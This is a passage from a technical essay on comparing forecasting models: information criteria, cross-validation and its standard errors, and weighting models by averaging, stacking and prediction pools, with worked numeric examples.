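Finally, all the criteria estimate the score on new data from the same process. In a regression, AIC, DIC and WAIC estimate the score for new outcomes at the same values of the explanatory variables, so they don't measure performance under the kind of extrapolation that Lindgren's simulation required.

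### What holds when the model is wrong

For more than two decades DIC had only a heuristic justification, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledged. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) give a rigorous one in *Deviance Information Criterion for Bayesian model selection*. They prove that, as the sample grows, the average of DIC converges to the expected deviance of a replicate data set of the same size under the plug-in forecast at the posterior mean. The proof allows weakly dependent observations.

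Their theorem also covers wrong models, but only if the error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In the limit, the curvature of the expected log-likelihood must match the variance of the log-likelihood's slope. The paper's example is a regression that omits a relevant variable whose true coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem doesn't cover models that stay wrong by a fixed amount, or models that treat hidden variables as parameters when the number of hidden variables grows with the sample.

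Suppose a model for a normal mean assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the real one is 2. The squared distances are then four times as large on average, and the optimism is 4 nats. DIC's penalty is still exactly 1, because p_D in this model doesn't depend on how scattered the data are.

The error can change a ranking. When the true mean is zero, a model that fixes the mean at zero should rank above this one. With a large sample, DIC still chooses the unnecessary free mean about 16 per cent of the time if both models have the right standard deviation, and 48 per cent of the time if both assume 1 when the truth is 2. WAIC does better in the second case, choosing the free mean 26 per cent of the time, because its penalty is calculated from the observations and rises to about 4. Takeuchi's information criterion corrects AIC for this kind of error, but Ding and colleagues say that people rarely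 use it because it is hard to compute.

The theorem by Li and colleagues doesn't favour DIC over AIC either. They point out that their justification would still hold with the best-fitting values in place of the posterior mean, or a plain count of parameters in place of p_D. DIC and AIC differ only by terms that shrink like 1/n. In their application to the labour-force participation of 753 women, p_D was 8.00 for one model and 8.03 for the other, and both had eight parameters. DIC was 921.40 for the probit model and 921.34 for the logit model. They call the logit model slightly better, but the difference of 0.06 in DIC is only 0.03 nats in total, too small to justify a preference.

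### The cost of holding data back

If their assumptions hold, there is a strong case for preferring information criteria to a test set, because they use more data. Diebold (2012) argues this most forcefully in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. Francis Diebold is an econometrician who co-invented the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of whether two sets of forecasts are equally accurate.

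Diebold reviews the standard ways to compare models and finds that the optimal procedure uses the full sample in each case. When one linear regression with normal noise is a special case of another, the optimal procedure is the F-test, which compares the sums of squared residuals over all the data. In large samples, the likelihood-ratio, Lagrange multiplier and Wald tests have the highest attainable power against small departures from the simpler model, and all three use every observation. Bayesian posterior odds depend on the marginal likelihood of all the data.

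When there are many candidate models, Diebold recommends AIC or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty is k log n instead of 2k. In a linear regression, both are equivalent to inflating the mean squared residual. With 100 observations and five parameters, AIC multiplies it by 1.11 and BIC by 1.26. Diebold argues that good estimates of out-of-sample error start from all the residuals and then transform them. A test set measures the error directly, but on fewer outcomes.

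The Bayesian part of this argument is weaker than it seems. The marginal likelihood is itself a predictive likelihood that scores every observation from the first onward, so Diebold's objection applies only to leaving out the early, prior-dependent terms.

AIC and BIC also serve different purposes. Ding and colleagues distinguish between consistency and efficiency. A consistent method picks the best candidate with a probability that approaches one as data accumulate, and BIC is consistent if the true model is among the candidates. An efficient method picks a model that forecasts nearly as well as the best candidate, and AIC is efficient if none of the candidates is true. Efficiency is more relevant for forecasting.

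One of their simulations shows why the true model may not be the best choice. They generated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten and fitted models with up to 15 lags. The model with ten lags forecast best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations but not with 100 or 500, because the error from estimating so many coefficients then outweighed the benefit of including them.

### Evidence from nested regressions

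Economists often find that a variable such as the dividend-price ratio predicts stock returns in the full sample but not in a test period. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute the common conclusion that the full-sample result is spurious. They show that, with the right critical values, neither in-sample nor out-of-sample tests reject a true null hypothesis of no predictability too often in large samples.

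They then compare how often the tests detect a real relationship. Their simulations use one persistent predictor, a 10 per cent significance level and test periods that begin after 30 to 70 per cent of the sample. The full-sample F-test and t-test had higher power than every out-of-sample test they tried, however strong the relationship was. The advantage was largest for the one-sided t-test, which can use an economic theory's prediction about the direction of the effect.

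These are large-sample results for nested linear regressions with stationary predictors and unpredictable errors of constant variance. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a relationship exists, not which model to forecast with, and they note that a wrong model may forecast better than the true one. In the normal-mean example, estimating the mean from n observations improves the forecasts only if the true mean is further than about 1/√n from zero. With 100 observations, that threshold is about 0.1, so if the true mean is 0.05, estimating it gives worse forecasts on average than assuming it is zero.

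Inoue and Kilian's other paper, *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (2006), compares information criteria with rankings by mean squared error in simulated out-of-sample forecasts, and allows for all the candidates being wrong. It shows that if the process is stationary, the information criteria are, under suitable conditions, consistent for the candidate closest to the truth. AIC, with its fixed penalty, doesn't satisfy those conditions in the normal-mean example, where it picks the needless parameter 16 per cent of the time however much data there is.

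*Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2015) explains why out-of-sample tests lose power. For nested regressions, it shows that the usual out-of-sample test statistics are equivalent in large samples to ordinary Wald statistics. A Wald statistic is the squared distance between an estimate and its value under the simpler model, measured in standard errors. An earlier version (Hansen and Timmermann, 2013) expresses the out-of-sample statistic as the difference between two Wald statistics.

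The normal mean gives an exact version of this result. One model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates it with a flat prior. The modeller uses the first m observations as a run-in and scores one-step forecasts, with refitting, on the rest. If a is the average of all n observations and b the average of the first m, the second model's lead in total log score is

½ (n a² − m b² − log(n/m)).

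Here n a² is the Wald statistic for the full sample and m b² is the Wald statistic for the run-in. So the test score subtracts the evidence in the run-in from the evidence in all the data. AIC selects the second model whenever n a² exceeds 2, without subtracting the run-in evidence.

With 100 observations, of which the first 50 are the run-in, the two methods make the wrong choice this often:

| True mean | Better model | Wrong choice by AIC on all 100 | Wrong choice by scores on the last 50 |
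|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean fixed at zero | 16% | 21% |
| 0.3 | Estimated mean | 6% | 18% |

AIC makes fewer mistakes in both cases. A longer test period doesn't simply close the gap, because the term log(n/m) acts as a penalty that grows as the run-in gets shorter. Ding and colleagues report the same pattern for one-step squared errors in regressions. The method behaves like BIC in large samples when scoring starts as early as possible, but it can behave like AIC when the run-in takes up nearly all the data.

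### If the process changes

This argument assumes that the future resembles the whole of the past. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi call it a forecast breakdown when a model performs significantly worse out of sample than expected from its fit to earlier data. Information criteria can't detect a breakdown, because they estimate future performance from that fit. Diebold acknowledges that comparing models under possible structural change is an open problem and cites Giacomini and Rossi's 2010 work on it.

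The formula for the normal mean shows how a test set can help when the process changes. Suppose the mean was 0.6 for the first 50 observations and has been zero since. The average of all 100 is about 0.3, and AIC favors the model with an estimated mean by 4 nats on average. The one-step scores on the last 50 favor the model with the mean fixed at zero by 4.8 nats on average. If the mean stays at zero, the test scores favor the better model, and a forecaster who followed AIC would lose about 0.05 nats on each future outcome. Subtracting the evidence from the run-in wasted information when the process was stable, but here it removes evidence that is out of date.

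A modeller who knew when the change happened could get the same benefit by computing AIC on only the last 50 observations. Test scores are more useful when nobody knows whether there was a change. But if the old regime returns, test scores mislead because they measure performance on the last 50 observations, which came from the newer regime.

Inoue and Kilian reply that instability often hurts out-of-sample tests more. They cite work by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken on predictors that work for only part of the sample. With enough data, the full-sample F-test is certain to detect such a relationship, while out-of-sample tests may miss it. Their one counterexample, which they consider unrealistic, has a coefficient that changes sign exactly halfway through the sample, so that the two halves cancel out. But this only supports using the F-test to find out whether a relationship ever existed.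 In the example with the changing mean, the F-test would correctly show that the mean hadn't always been zero, which wouldn't help someone forecast the next outcome.

Real data can also drift gradually, as the Student t model's results on stock returns suggested. A criterion computed on 30 years of returns would estimate that model's average performance over past conditions instead of its performance under current ones.

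### If the modeller tries many models

A second objection is that modellers rarely compare only two models. Suppose someone tests 20 useless, mutually independent predictors, one at a time, against a model with none. Each has a 16 per cent chance of beating that model on AIC, so the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. With BIC and 100 observations it is 48 per cent. Each criterion's penalty corrects for fitting a model's parameters but not for choosing the best of the 20 models.

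Diebold says that AIC and BIC guard against this kind of overfitting in large samples. In this example BIC does, because its penalty grows with the sample size until each useless predictor has almost no chance of being selected, but AIC does not. Diebold also grants that with finite data every method is vulnerable to a determined search.

An untouched test set solves the problem as long as the modeller looks at it only once. Inoue and Kilian argue that people rarely work this way. Researchers who see poor test results can try another predictor and rerun the test before they publish. Several researchers may also try different predictors on the same data, with only the successes getting published. Using a test set also means choosing where the test period begins, which full-sample methods don't require, and a modeller can search over that choice too.

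Inoue and Kilian propose raising the critical values of both kinds of test to allow for the search. In their simulations with two candidate predictors, the one-sided t-test on the full sample had more power than every out-of-sample test. The F-test was more powerful than tests with a single fixed split, but whether it was more powerful than tests with repeated refitting depended on the strength of the relationship and the length of the test period. The adjustment requires a list of everything the researcher tried, which is feasible for linear regressions on a fixed set of predictors but not for an open-ended search.

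### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold argues against using test sets to compare models, but still recommends the Diebold–Mariano test for comparing forecasts, which is what it was meant for. It could be used, for example, to compare inflation forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters with forecasts derived from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Neither source has a likelihood, a parameter count or anything to refit, so only their past forecasts can be compared. The same is true of expert judgement and of proprietary models whose workings the user can't see.

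The argument for using the full sample applies when the modeller has the models themselves and creates the "out-of-sample" forecasts afterwards by withholding the later data. Even then, Diebold finds such forecasts useful for showing when and why one model did better, for instance in recessions but not in expansions. They fairly reconstruct what a forecaster would have predicted only if each forecast uses the data as published at the time, which matters for economic statistics that agencies later revise.

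Kolev and Ross had the models themselves, not just their forecasts, so Diebold's argument favours their DIC results over scores on 20 or 46 earthquakes. This assumes that DIC's penalty was right for a model with a flexible part and that the pattern of earthquakes did not change.

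## The case for cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every observation once as a test case, so a modeller with 40 observations does not have to choose between a short test set and a penalty formula. It leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, scores the model's forecasts of the part left out, and repeats this until every observation has a score. All 40 scores count towards the ranking, and each comes from a forecast made without the outcome being scored.

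In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fit uses 39 of the 40 observations. Ten-fold cross-validation takes only ten fits, but each uses 36 observations.

### Leave-one-out on four observations

The earlier example had four observations, a known standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on the mean. To score the observation 1.5, the modeller fits the model to the other three, which average −0.1. The posterior for the mean has variance 1/3, so the forecast is normal around −0.1 with variance 4/3. The modeller computes the other three scores the same way.

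| Observation left out | Average of the other three | Distance from forecast centre | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.70 | 1.60 | −2.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | −1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −1.09 |
| 1.5 | −0.10 | 1.60 | −2.02 |
| Total | | | −6.22 |

DIC and WAIC gave −6.16 and −6.17 for the same data. Leave-one-out is slightly pessimistic because it scores forecasts based on three observations, while the modeller will use all four. Averaged over many data sets, the leave-one-out total is −6.25, while the forecast based on all four observations scores −6.12 on four new ones. With 40 observations, this bias is only about 0.01 nats.

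### Reweighting draws instead of refitting

Fitting a Bayesian model once per observation can take days. A shortcut uses the draws from a single fit to all the data. The posterior given all the data is proportional to the posterior without observation i multiplied by the density of that observation. Dividing by that density therefore removes the observation's influence. Each parameter draw gets a weight of one over the density it gives to the observation, and the leave-one-out density becomes

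p(yᵢ given the others) ≈ 1 / (average over the draws of 1/p(yᵢ given the draw)).

In an earlier example, two equally plausible parameter values gave densities of 0.4 and 0.1 for an outcome, so the forecast density was 0.25. If that outcome was part of the fitting data, leaving it out weights the two values in the ratio 1 to 4. The leave-one-out density is then 0.16, and the log score falls from −1.39 to −1.83.

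When an observation strongly influences the fit, a few draws under which it is very unlikely get enormous weights and dominate the result. To limit this, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values from the fitted distribution. With 4,000 draws, it smooths about 190 weights.

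The fitted shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is and so indicates whether the estimate is reliable. Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly as draws increase. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the estimate is still reliable with more than about 2,000 draws. Above 0.7, the usual advice is to refit the model without that observation.

In a linear model with normal noise of known variance 1, an observation's k equals p, the posterior variance of its predicted value. A draw z standard deviations out has a weight of roughly e^(pz²/2), and the probability of a draw that far out falls like e^(−z²/2). The chance that a weight exceeds t therefore falls like t^(−1/p), which is a Pareto tail with k = p. Since p is also the observation's contribution to DIC's effective number of parameters, an observation with a k of 0.7 contributes 0.7 of a parameter. By Plummer's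 formula, its contribution to DIC's penalty should then be 2.33 instead of 0.7. With a finite number of draws, the estimated k can be higher than p for an outlying observation.

Refitting can fail too. If the left-out observation is an outlier, hardly any draws from the new fit reach the parameter values that would make it likely, and the average over the draws is biased. *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* tested the methods in 100 runs on each of 37 combinations of models and data. The smoothed shortcut was trustworthy only when every observation's k was below 0.7. Refitting sometimes gave wrong answers, but an error estimate computed from its draws flagged these cases. Moment matching, which shifts and rescales the existing draws to resemble those of a refit, was more useful as a check than as a replacement.

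### AIC as an approximation to leave-one-out

In 1977 the statistician Mervyn Stone showed that choosing a model by AIC is equivalent, in large samples, to choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance shows why, if the forecasts are plug-in forecasts, as AIC assumes. Leaving out one of the n observations moves the average away from it, which multiplies its distance from the centre of the forecast by n/(n − 1). If the model is right, leaving out each observation in turn lowers the total log score by (2n − 1)/(2n − 2) nats on average. That is 1.17 nats with four observations and 1.005 with 100, while AIC subtracts exactly 1 nat for the one estimated parameter.

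In the earlier case where the model assumes a standard deviation of 1 and the truth is 2, leave-one-out subtracts about 4 nats, which matches the real optimism, whereas AIC and DIC still subtract 1. Supporters of cross-validation can therefore present AIC as a shortcut that depends on the model being nearly right. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (Liu and Rue, 2022) stresses that the large-sample equivalence of leave-one-out with AIC and WAIC also assumes independent observations from the same distribution.

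### The standard error of a difference

Cross-validation yields a score for every observation, so the spread of the scores can show how uncertain a ranking is. Let dᵢ be the log score of one model on observation i minus that of the other, with both models fitted to the remaining observations. The estimated lead is the sum of the dᵢ, and its standard error is

√( n/(n − 1) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² ),

where d̄ is the average difference. This is the standard deviation of the differences multiplied by √n.

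Forecasts A and B have no parameters, so their scores on the five invented outcomes are already leave-one-out scores. A led by 0.58 nats, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.00. If the uncertainty in this difference is normally distributed, the probability that A is the better forecast is 0.61.

The loo package for R reports these standard errors alongside the smoothed estimates, according to its manual, *Efficient Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation and WAIC for Bayesian Models* (2026). The normal approximation treats the observed differences as a sample from all future ones. But the differences aren't independent, because each observation is used to forecast all the others, and in general the variance of their sum has no unbiased estimator.

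### Three situations in which the standard error misleads

In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020, substantially revised in 2025), Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues tested how reliable this standard error is. They simulated 2,000 data sets in each setting, with between 16 and 1,024 observations, and compared two regressions that differed by one predictor. They then checked the stated uncertainty against the models' real difference on new data. It was unreliable when the models made very similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that neither model fit, and when there were few observations. The Bayesian bootstrap, which replaces the normal distribution with random reweightings of the differences, did no better.

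The trouble with similar models appears in the example where one model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates it. Suppose the true mean is zero and the sample size n is large, and let z be the sample average divided by its standard error. The leave-one-out estimate of the fixed-mean model's lead is then 1 − z²/2 nats, with a standard error of about |z|. Its actual lead over the next n observations is z²/2 nats.

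| z | Estimated lead of the fixed mean | Standard error | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The estimated difference in predictive performance and the true difference move in opposite directions. When the sample average is far from zero by chance, estimating the mean rather than fixing it at zero appears to help on the data but makes forecasts of new data worse. When the average is close to zero, the standard error of the estimated difference is far too small.

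The error of the estimate is 1 − z², however many observations there are. Because z² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the error has a long negative tail, with a skewness of −2√2, or about −2.83. Sivula and colleagues prove that this is the limiting skewness for a regression with one useless predictor. If the predictor has any real effect, the skewness shrinks toward zero as the number of observations grows, though a tiny effect can require a very long series.

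These mistakes usually involve small score differences. Leave-one-out, like AIC, selects the needless mean whenever z² exceeds 2, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The needless mean leads by 4 nats or more only when z² is at least 10, which happens about once in 640 samples.

Outliers do more damage, as in a study of sleep restriction that recorded the reaction times of 18 people who slept three hours a night for a week. One model gave each person their own baseline, and a richer one also gave each person their own rate of slowing down. With normal noise, the richer model led by 12.7 nats with a standard error of 9.8. Two clear outliers had inflated the estimated noise and made the forecasts too wide for everyone else. With Student t noise in both models, the lead rose to 45.4 nats and the standard error fell to 8.5.

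Sivula and colleagues recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them, which deals with most outliers. If the difference is below 4 nats, they consider the models similar enough to use either for prediction. When one model contains the other, they lean towards the larger one, since the posterior of the extra term is informative. With fewer than 100 observations, they think the standard error is probably too small and suggest doubling it as a rough precaution. They don't recommend a fixed probability threshold for choosing a model.

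The loo package has applied two of these thresholds since version 2.10.0. It flags comparisons with fewer than 100 observations or a difference below 4 nats, and shows only the sample size warning if both apply.

### An example with seventeen primates

One of the paper's examples uses data on 17 primate species to test whether the energy content of a species' milk depends on the share of its brain that is neocortex and on the logarithm of the female's body mass. The paper compares each regression with a model that has only a constant.

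| Predictors | Lead over the constant, in nats | Standard error | Probability of being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Body mass | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Both | 4.2 | 2.4 | 0.96 |

Neither predictor is useful alone, but together they seem to be. They are correlated and have opposite effects on the milk, so leaving one out of the model hides the other's effect. Doubling the standard error for the model with both predictors lowers the probability that it is better from 0.96 to 0.81.

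The lead of 4.2 nats is barely above the threshold, and small changes in the analysis shift it. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, Vehtari (2025) published the code for the example and a run that gave 4.0. In an updated version with the same title, Vehtari and Bockting (2025) fit the models with different software and got 3.3, with a standard error of 2.0. The drop is probably due to the prior on the coefficients, which only the original code rescaled to fit the data. They now conclude that there is "no practical or statistical difference" between the models' predictions.

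The statistical half of that conclusion is better supported than the practical half. A lead of 3.3 nats over 17 species is 0.19 nats per species, so the better model gives a typical outcome about 21 per cent more density. Over 100 new species the lead would reach 19 nats, if it is real. When the lead is below the threshold of 4 nats, the data are too weak to rank two models reliably, but whether the difference matters in practice depends on how many forecasts the model will make.

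### Order in time and space

Leave-one-out can also test the wrong kind of prediction. If the modeller leaves out a Wednesday from a daily series, the fitting data still include Tuesday and Thursday, so the model only has to fill a gap. Someone forecasting Wednesday's value on Tuesday doesn't have Thursday's. Similarly, when a rainfall station is left out of a map, its neighbours are still in the fitting data. The resulting scores overrate flexible models that follow the data closely from point to point, since these models do well between known points but may do badly beyond them.

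The choice of which data to leave out can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each value in a long series is 0.4 times the previous value plus normal noise, and the values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One model treats the values as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The other is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a normal step. The step variance that best fits the series is 1.2. Both models are wrong. When one value is missing, the random walk forecasts it as the average of its two neighbours, with a variance of 0.6. When it forecasts one step ahead, it predicts the latest value, with a variance of 1.2. The expected results are as follows.

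| Left out when forecasting a value | Random walk's lead per value, in nats |
|---|---|
| That value only | 0.105 |
| That value and the one on each side | −0.088 |
| That value and all later ones | −0.091 |
| That value, the four before it and all later ones | −0.561 |

With 100 values, leave-one-out favours the random walk by 10.5 nats on average, while one-step forecasts favour the independent model by 9.1. More data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the two methods measure different things.

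Leave-future-out cross-validation scores each observation with a model fitted only to earlier ones. For forecasts one step ahead, this is the sequential predictive likelihood with refitting described earlier, and it has the same drawback of leaving the first part of the series unscored because the model needs it for the initial fit. It can also score blocks of several future values, which is useful to forecasters who have to plan further ahead.

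An exact calculation needs a new fit at every step, so a series of 200 observations with a run-in of 25 takes 175 fits. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, adapt the reweighting shortcut to avoid most of them. The modeller fits the model to the run-in and then moves forward through the series. As each outcome arrives, the method multiplies the weight of each parameter draw by the density that draw gave the outcome. This adds an observation, whereas leave-one-out divides by the density to remove one. When k crosses a threshold, the modeller refits the model to all the data so far and resets the weights to be equal. Bürkner and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.5 to 0.7. A higher threshold saves refits but reduces accuracy. Working backwards from the full series needs more refits and isn't more accurate, because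 a posterior based on more data is too narrow to approximate one based on less.

For other kinds of dependence, the modeller can leave out a whole group of related observations along with the one to be scored. Liu and Rue use the example of pupils in classes, classes in schools and schools in regions. Leave-one-out measures how well a model predicts another pupil in a class that is already in the training data. The modeller has to leave out the pupil's entire class to test forecasts for pupils in a new class, and the entire school to test forecasts for pupils in a new school. Liu and Rue point out that with dependent data there is no single "new observation" to predict, so the modeller has to say which prediction task matters.

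When there is no obvious grouping, Liu and Rue construct the groups automatically. For each observation, their method leaves out the others whose underlying predicted values are most strongly correlated with its own. It uses correlation because, if two normal quantities have correlation ρ, knowing one reduces the variance of the other by a fraction ρ². The user chooses only how difficult the prediction task should be. In a simple time series, the method removes a stretch of values centred on the one to be scored, as in the second row of the table. It works for latent Gaussian models, which include many spatial and temporal models, and the R-INLA software uses an approximation to avoid refitting. Aritz Adin and colleagues apply the method to spatial data.

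Automatic groups are built from the fitted model's correlations, so two rival models can get different groups and be tested on tasks of different difficulty. A fair ranking needs the same groups for both. Automatic groups are also a compromise for forecasting in time, because the fitting data still include some observations from after the time being predicted.

### Short series

Cross-validation on a series of 40 observations produces 40 scores, but these may contain much less information than 40 independent scores would. Suppose the score differences between two models have a correlation of 0.5 from one observation to the next, halving with each further step. The 40 differences then estimate the average difference only about as precisely as 14 independent ones would. The usual standard error formula ignores this correlation and gives a result that is too small by a factor of about 1.7.

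Changing what to leave out doesn't solve this. With a run-in of 25 observations, leave-future-out has only 15 outcomes left to score. With 200 pupils in eight classes, leaving out one class at a time and scoring its pupils jointly gives only eight scores. Sivula and colleagues expect the reliability of such a comparison to depend more on the number of groups than on the number of pupils. They also note that leave-future-out scores aren't interchangeable, because later forecasts use more data, though this should matter little in a long series.

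Cross-validation also can't test a model on events missing from the record. A short series, like a small test set, usually lacks the rare large values that can make a wide forecast such as B the better one.

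## The case for weighting models instead of choosing one

A forecaster whose record is too short to separate A from B can issue a weighted average of their two densities. This average is also a density, so the forecaster can score it like any other forecast. People who favour this approach think a small test set rarely justifies discarding a model. A led B by 0.58 nats over the five invented outcomes, and choosing A on that basis treats weak evidence as conclusive.

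### Three ways to set the weights

In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is its posterior probability. This is its prior weight multiplied by its marginal likelihood, the density it gave to all the data, and then rescaled so that the weights add up to one. As Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, shows, weights of this kind maximise

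Σₖ wₖ log Pₖ − Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ/πₖ),

where Pₖ is the marginal likelihood of model k, πₖ is its prior weight and wₖ is its new weight. The left-hand sum is a weighted average of the models' total log scores. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the prior ones, and it holds the weights back. With two models and equal prior weights it can't exceed 0.693, while the gap between the models' total scores usually keeps growing as data accumulate. One model therefore ends up with practically all the weight, even if a mixture would forecast better.

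The optimal prediction pool of Geweke and Amisano uses the weights that maximise the log score of the average itself:

Σₜ log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yₜ) ).

Here pₖ(yₜ) is the density that model k gave to outcome t in advance. Because the averaging happens inside the logarithm, a model gains weight by doing well on outcomes that the others handle badly. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two outcomes. A steady model gives both of them a density of 0.4, and two erratic models give densities of 0.1 and 1.0, in opposite orders. The steady model has the best total score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each erratic one, but gets no weight. Weighting the two erratic models equally gives both outcomes a density of 0.55, for a total of −1.20, so choosing the model with the best individual score would discard both models in the best combination.

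Stacking applies the same objective to data that need not have a time order, with leave-one-out densities in place of the one-step forecasts:

Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ given the others) ).

Statisticians had long used stacking to combine point forecasts. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) extended it to whole distributions in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* and computed the densities with the reweighting shortcut described in the previous section.

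One example from Yao and colleagues has eight candidate forecasts, all normal with a standard deviation of 1 and centred on the integers from 1 to 8. The outcomes actually centre on 3.4. Bayesian model averaging settles on the forecast centred on 3, which scores 0.08 nats per outcome worse than the true distribution. A mixture with weights of 0.6 on that forecast and 0.4 on the one centred on 4 scores only about 0.01 worse. They also added extra copies of the forecast centred on 4. Each copy brought its own prior weight, so Bayesian model averaging moved towards 4 and did worse, while stacking's forecasts did not change.

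A scheme that takes less computation replaces the log marginal likelihood in Bayesian model averaging with a score estimated by AIC or leave-one-out. The resulting Akaike-style weights avoid the marginal likelihood's sensitivity to the prior, but they can favor one model far too strongly. In the comparison on 17 primate species, the larger model's lead of 3.3 nats would give it a weight of 0.96, although the standard error of that lead was 2.0. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the weights under many random reweightings of the observations and average the results, which moves the weights away from 0 and 1.

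### How far an average can fall behind

Averaging comes with a guarantee that choosing doesn't have. Suppose A and B start with weights of one half each. After every outcome, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, then rescales. This is Bayesian model averaging carried out one step at a time. Let P_A and P_B be the densities that A and B gave to the whole sequence. By the multiplication rule, the densities from the successive averaged forecasts multiply to

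½ P_A + ½ P_B.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is at least half the larger of P_A and P_B. The updated average's total log score is therefore at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, below that of the better forecast, however long the sequence. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) show in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that, in general, the shortfall is at most minus the logarithm of the best model's prior weight. For ten models with equal prior weights, the limit is 2.30 nats. The proof assumes nothing about how the outcomes are generated, so the bound holds even if every model is wrong.

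The drawback is that the updated average can never score higher than the better model, because the same formula makes its score an average of P_A and P_B, which can't exceed the larger of them.

A fixed equal pool, by contrast, keeps both weights at one half throughout. Its density is at least half the larger of the two models' densities on each outcome, so it can trail the better model by up to 0.693 nats per outcome, and these losses add up. Over several outcomes, it can also score higher than both models, as it does on the five in the earlier table.

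| Outcome y | A | B | Weight on A before the outcome | Updated average | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.04 | −1.64 | 0.50 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| −1.0 | −1.42 | −1.74 | 0.65 | −1.52 | −1.57 |
| 0.2 | −0.94 | −1.62 | 0.71 | −1.09 | −1.22 |
| −0.8 | −1.24 | −1.69 | 0.83 | −1.30 | −1.44 |
| 2.4 | −3.80 | −2.33 | 0.89 | −3.48 | −2.82 |
| Total | −8.44 | −9.02 | | −8.69 | −8.34 |

The updated average had most of its weight on A when the outcome of 2.4 occurred, and its total log score was 0.25 nats lower than A's. The equal pool scored slightly worse than A on each ordinary outcome but much better on the large one, and its total was 0.10 nats higher than A's.

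The protection is clearer at a more extreme outcome, such as 3.5, where A scores −7.04, B scores −3.14 and the equal pool scores −3.82. The pool is 0.67 nats behind B but 3.22 ahead of A. If 3.5 is the first outcome, the updated average also scores −3.82, and its weight on B then rises to 0.98. With a second outcome of 3.5, the updated average would fall only another 0.02 nats behind B, while the equal pool would fall another 0.67 behind. After ten such outcomes, the equal pool would be 6.7 nats behind B.

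The limit on each outcome comes from the log score. For point forecasts, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) reports that equal weighting performs well on average but has no bound on its worst case.

How does the equal pool compare with simply choosing whichever forecast leads on a small test set? These are the average losses per later outcome, in nats, relative to the forecast that is right:

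| | Leader after five outcomes | Leader after ten outcomes | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A is right | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| If B is right | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With five outcomes, the pool does better in the worst case, but with ten, choosing the leader does at least as well whichever forecast is right. So ten outcomes can be enough to choose between two forecasts this different, if one of them is correct.

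The pool's advantage is much clearer when both models are wrong. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of outcomes came from a much wider distribution, B is slightly better than A, and the equal pool beats B by an average of 0.20 nats per outcome. The pool does better because A describes the ordinary outcomes well and B limits the loss on the rare ones. The updated average would eventually put nearly all its weight on B and lose this gain.

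### A pool of stock-return models

The same is true of the six models of S&P 500 returns. The optimal pool gives positive weight to three of them: the GARCH model with Student t shocks, the hierarchical Markov mixture and EGARCH. EGARCH is included even though it scored 232 nats below the best model on its own. With weights re-estimated every day using only past scores, the pool scored −9,267.8 over the 7,324 days, nearly 50 nats better than the best single model.

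Geweke and Amisano then removed each of the three models in turn and recomputed the best weights for the whole period. Removing the Markov mixture lowered the log score by 31 nats, removing EGARCH lowered it by 19 and removing the Student t model lowered it by 16. The weights were in the opposite order, with the Student t model's the largest and the Markov mixture's the smallest. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that a model is hard to replace, because another model in the pool may make similar forecasts.

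The daily weights varied considerably, but the log score hardly depended on them. An equally weighted pool of the three models scored −9,265.6, about 2 nats better than the re-estimated weights. This comparison favors equal weights, because the three models were chosen from the six using the optimal pool for the full period.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights do surprisingly well in many other studies too. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) traces the finding to 2004 work by James Stock and Mark Watson, who found that the best methods for combining point forecasts often adapted little or not at all to the data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle because weights chosen for their past performance ought to beat equal weights.

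The usual explanation is estimation error. If the best weight is one half, a weight estimated from data can only be worse. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, also cites Graham Elliott's result that the gain from using the best weights instead of equal ones is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them.

Forecasts A and B show how unstable the estimates can be. After the first four outcomes in the table, the optimal pool gives A all the weight, because A scored higher every time. The fifth outcome, 2.4, cuts A's weight to 0.74. If it had been 2.8, the weight would have fallen to 0.59.

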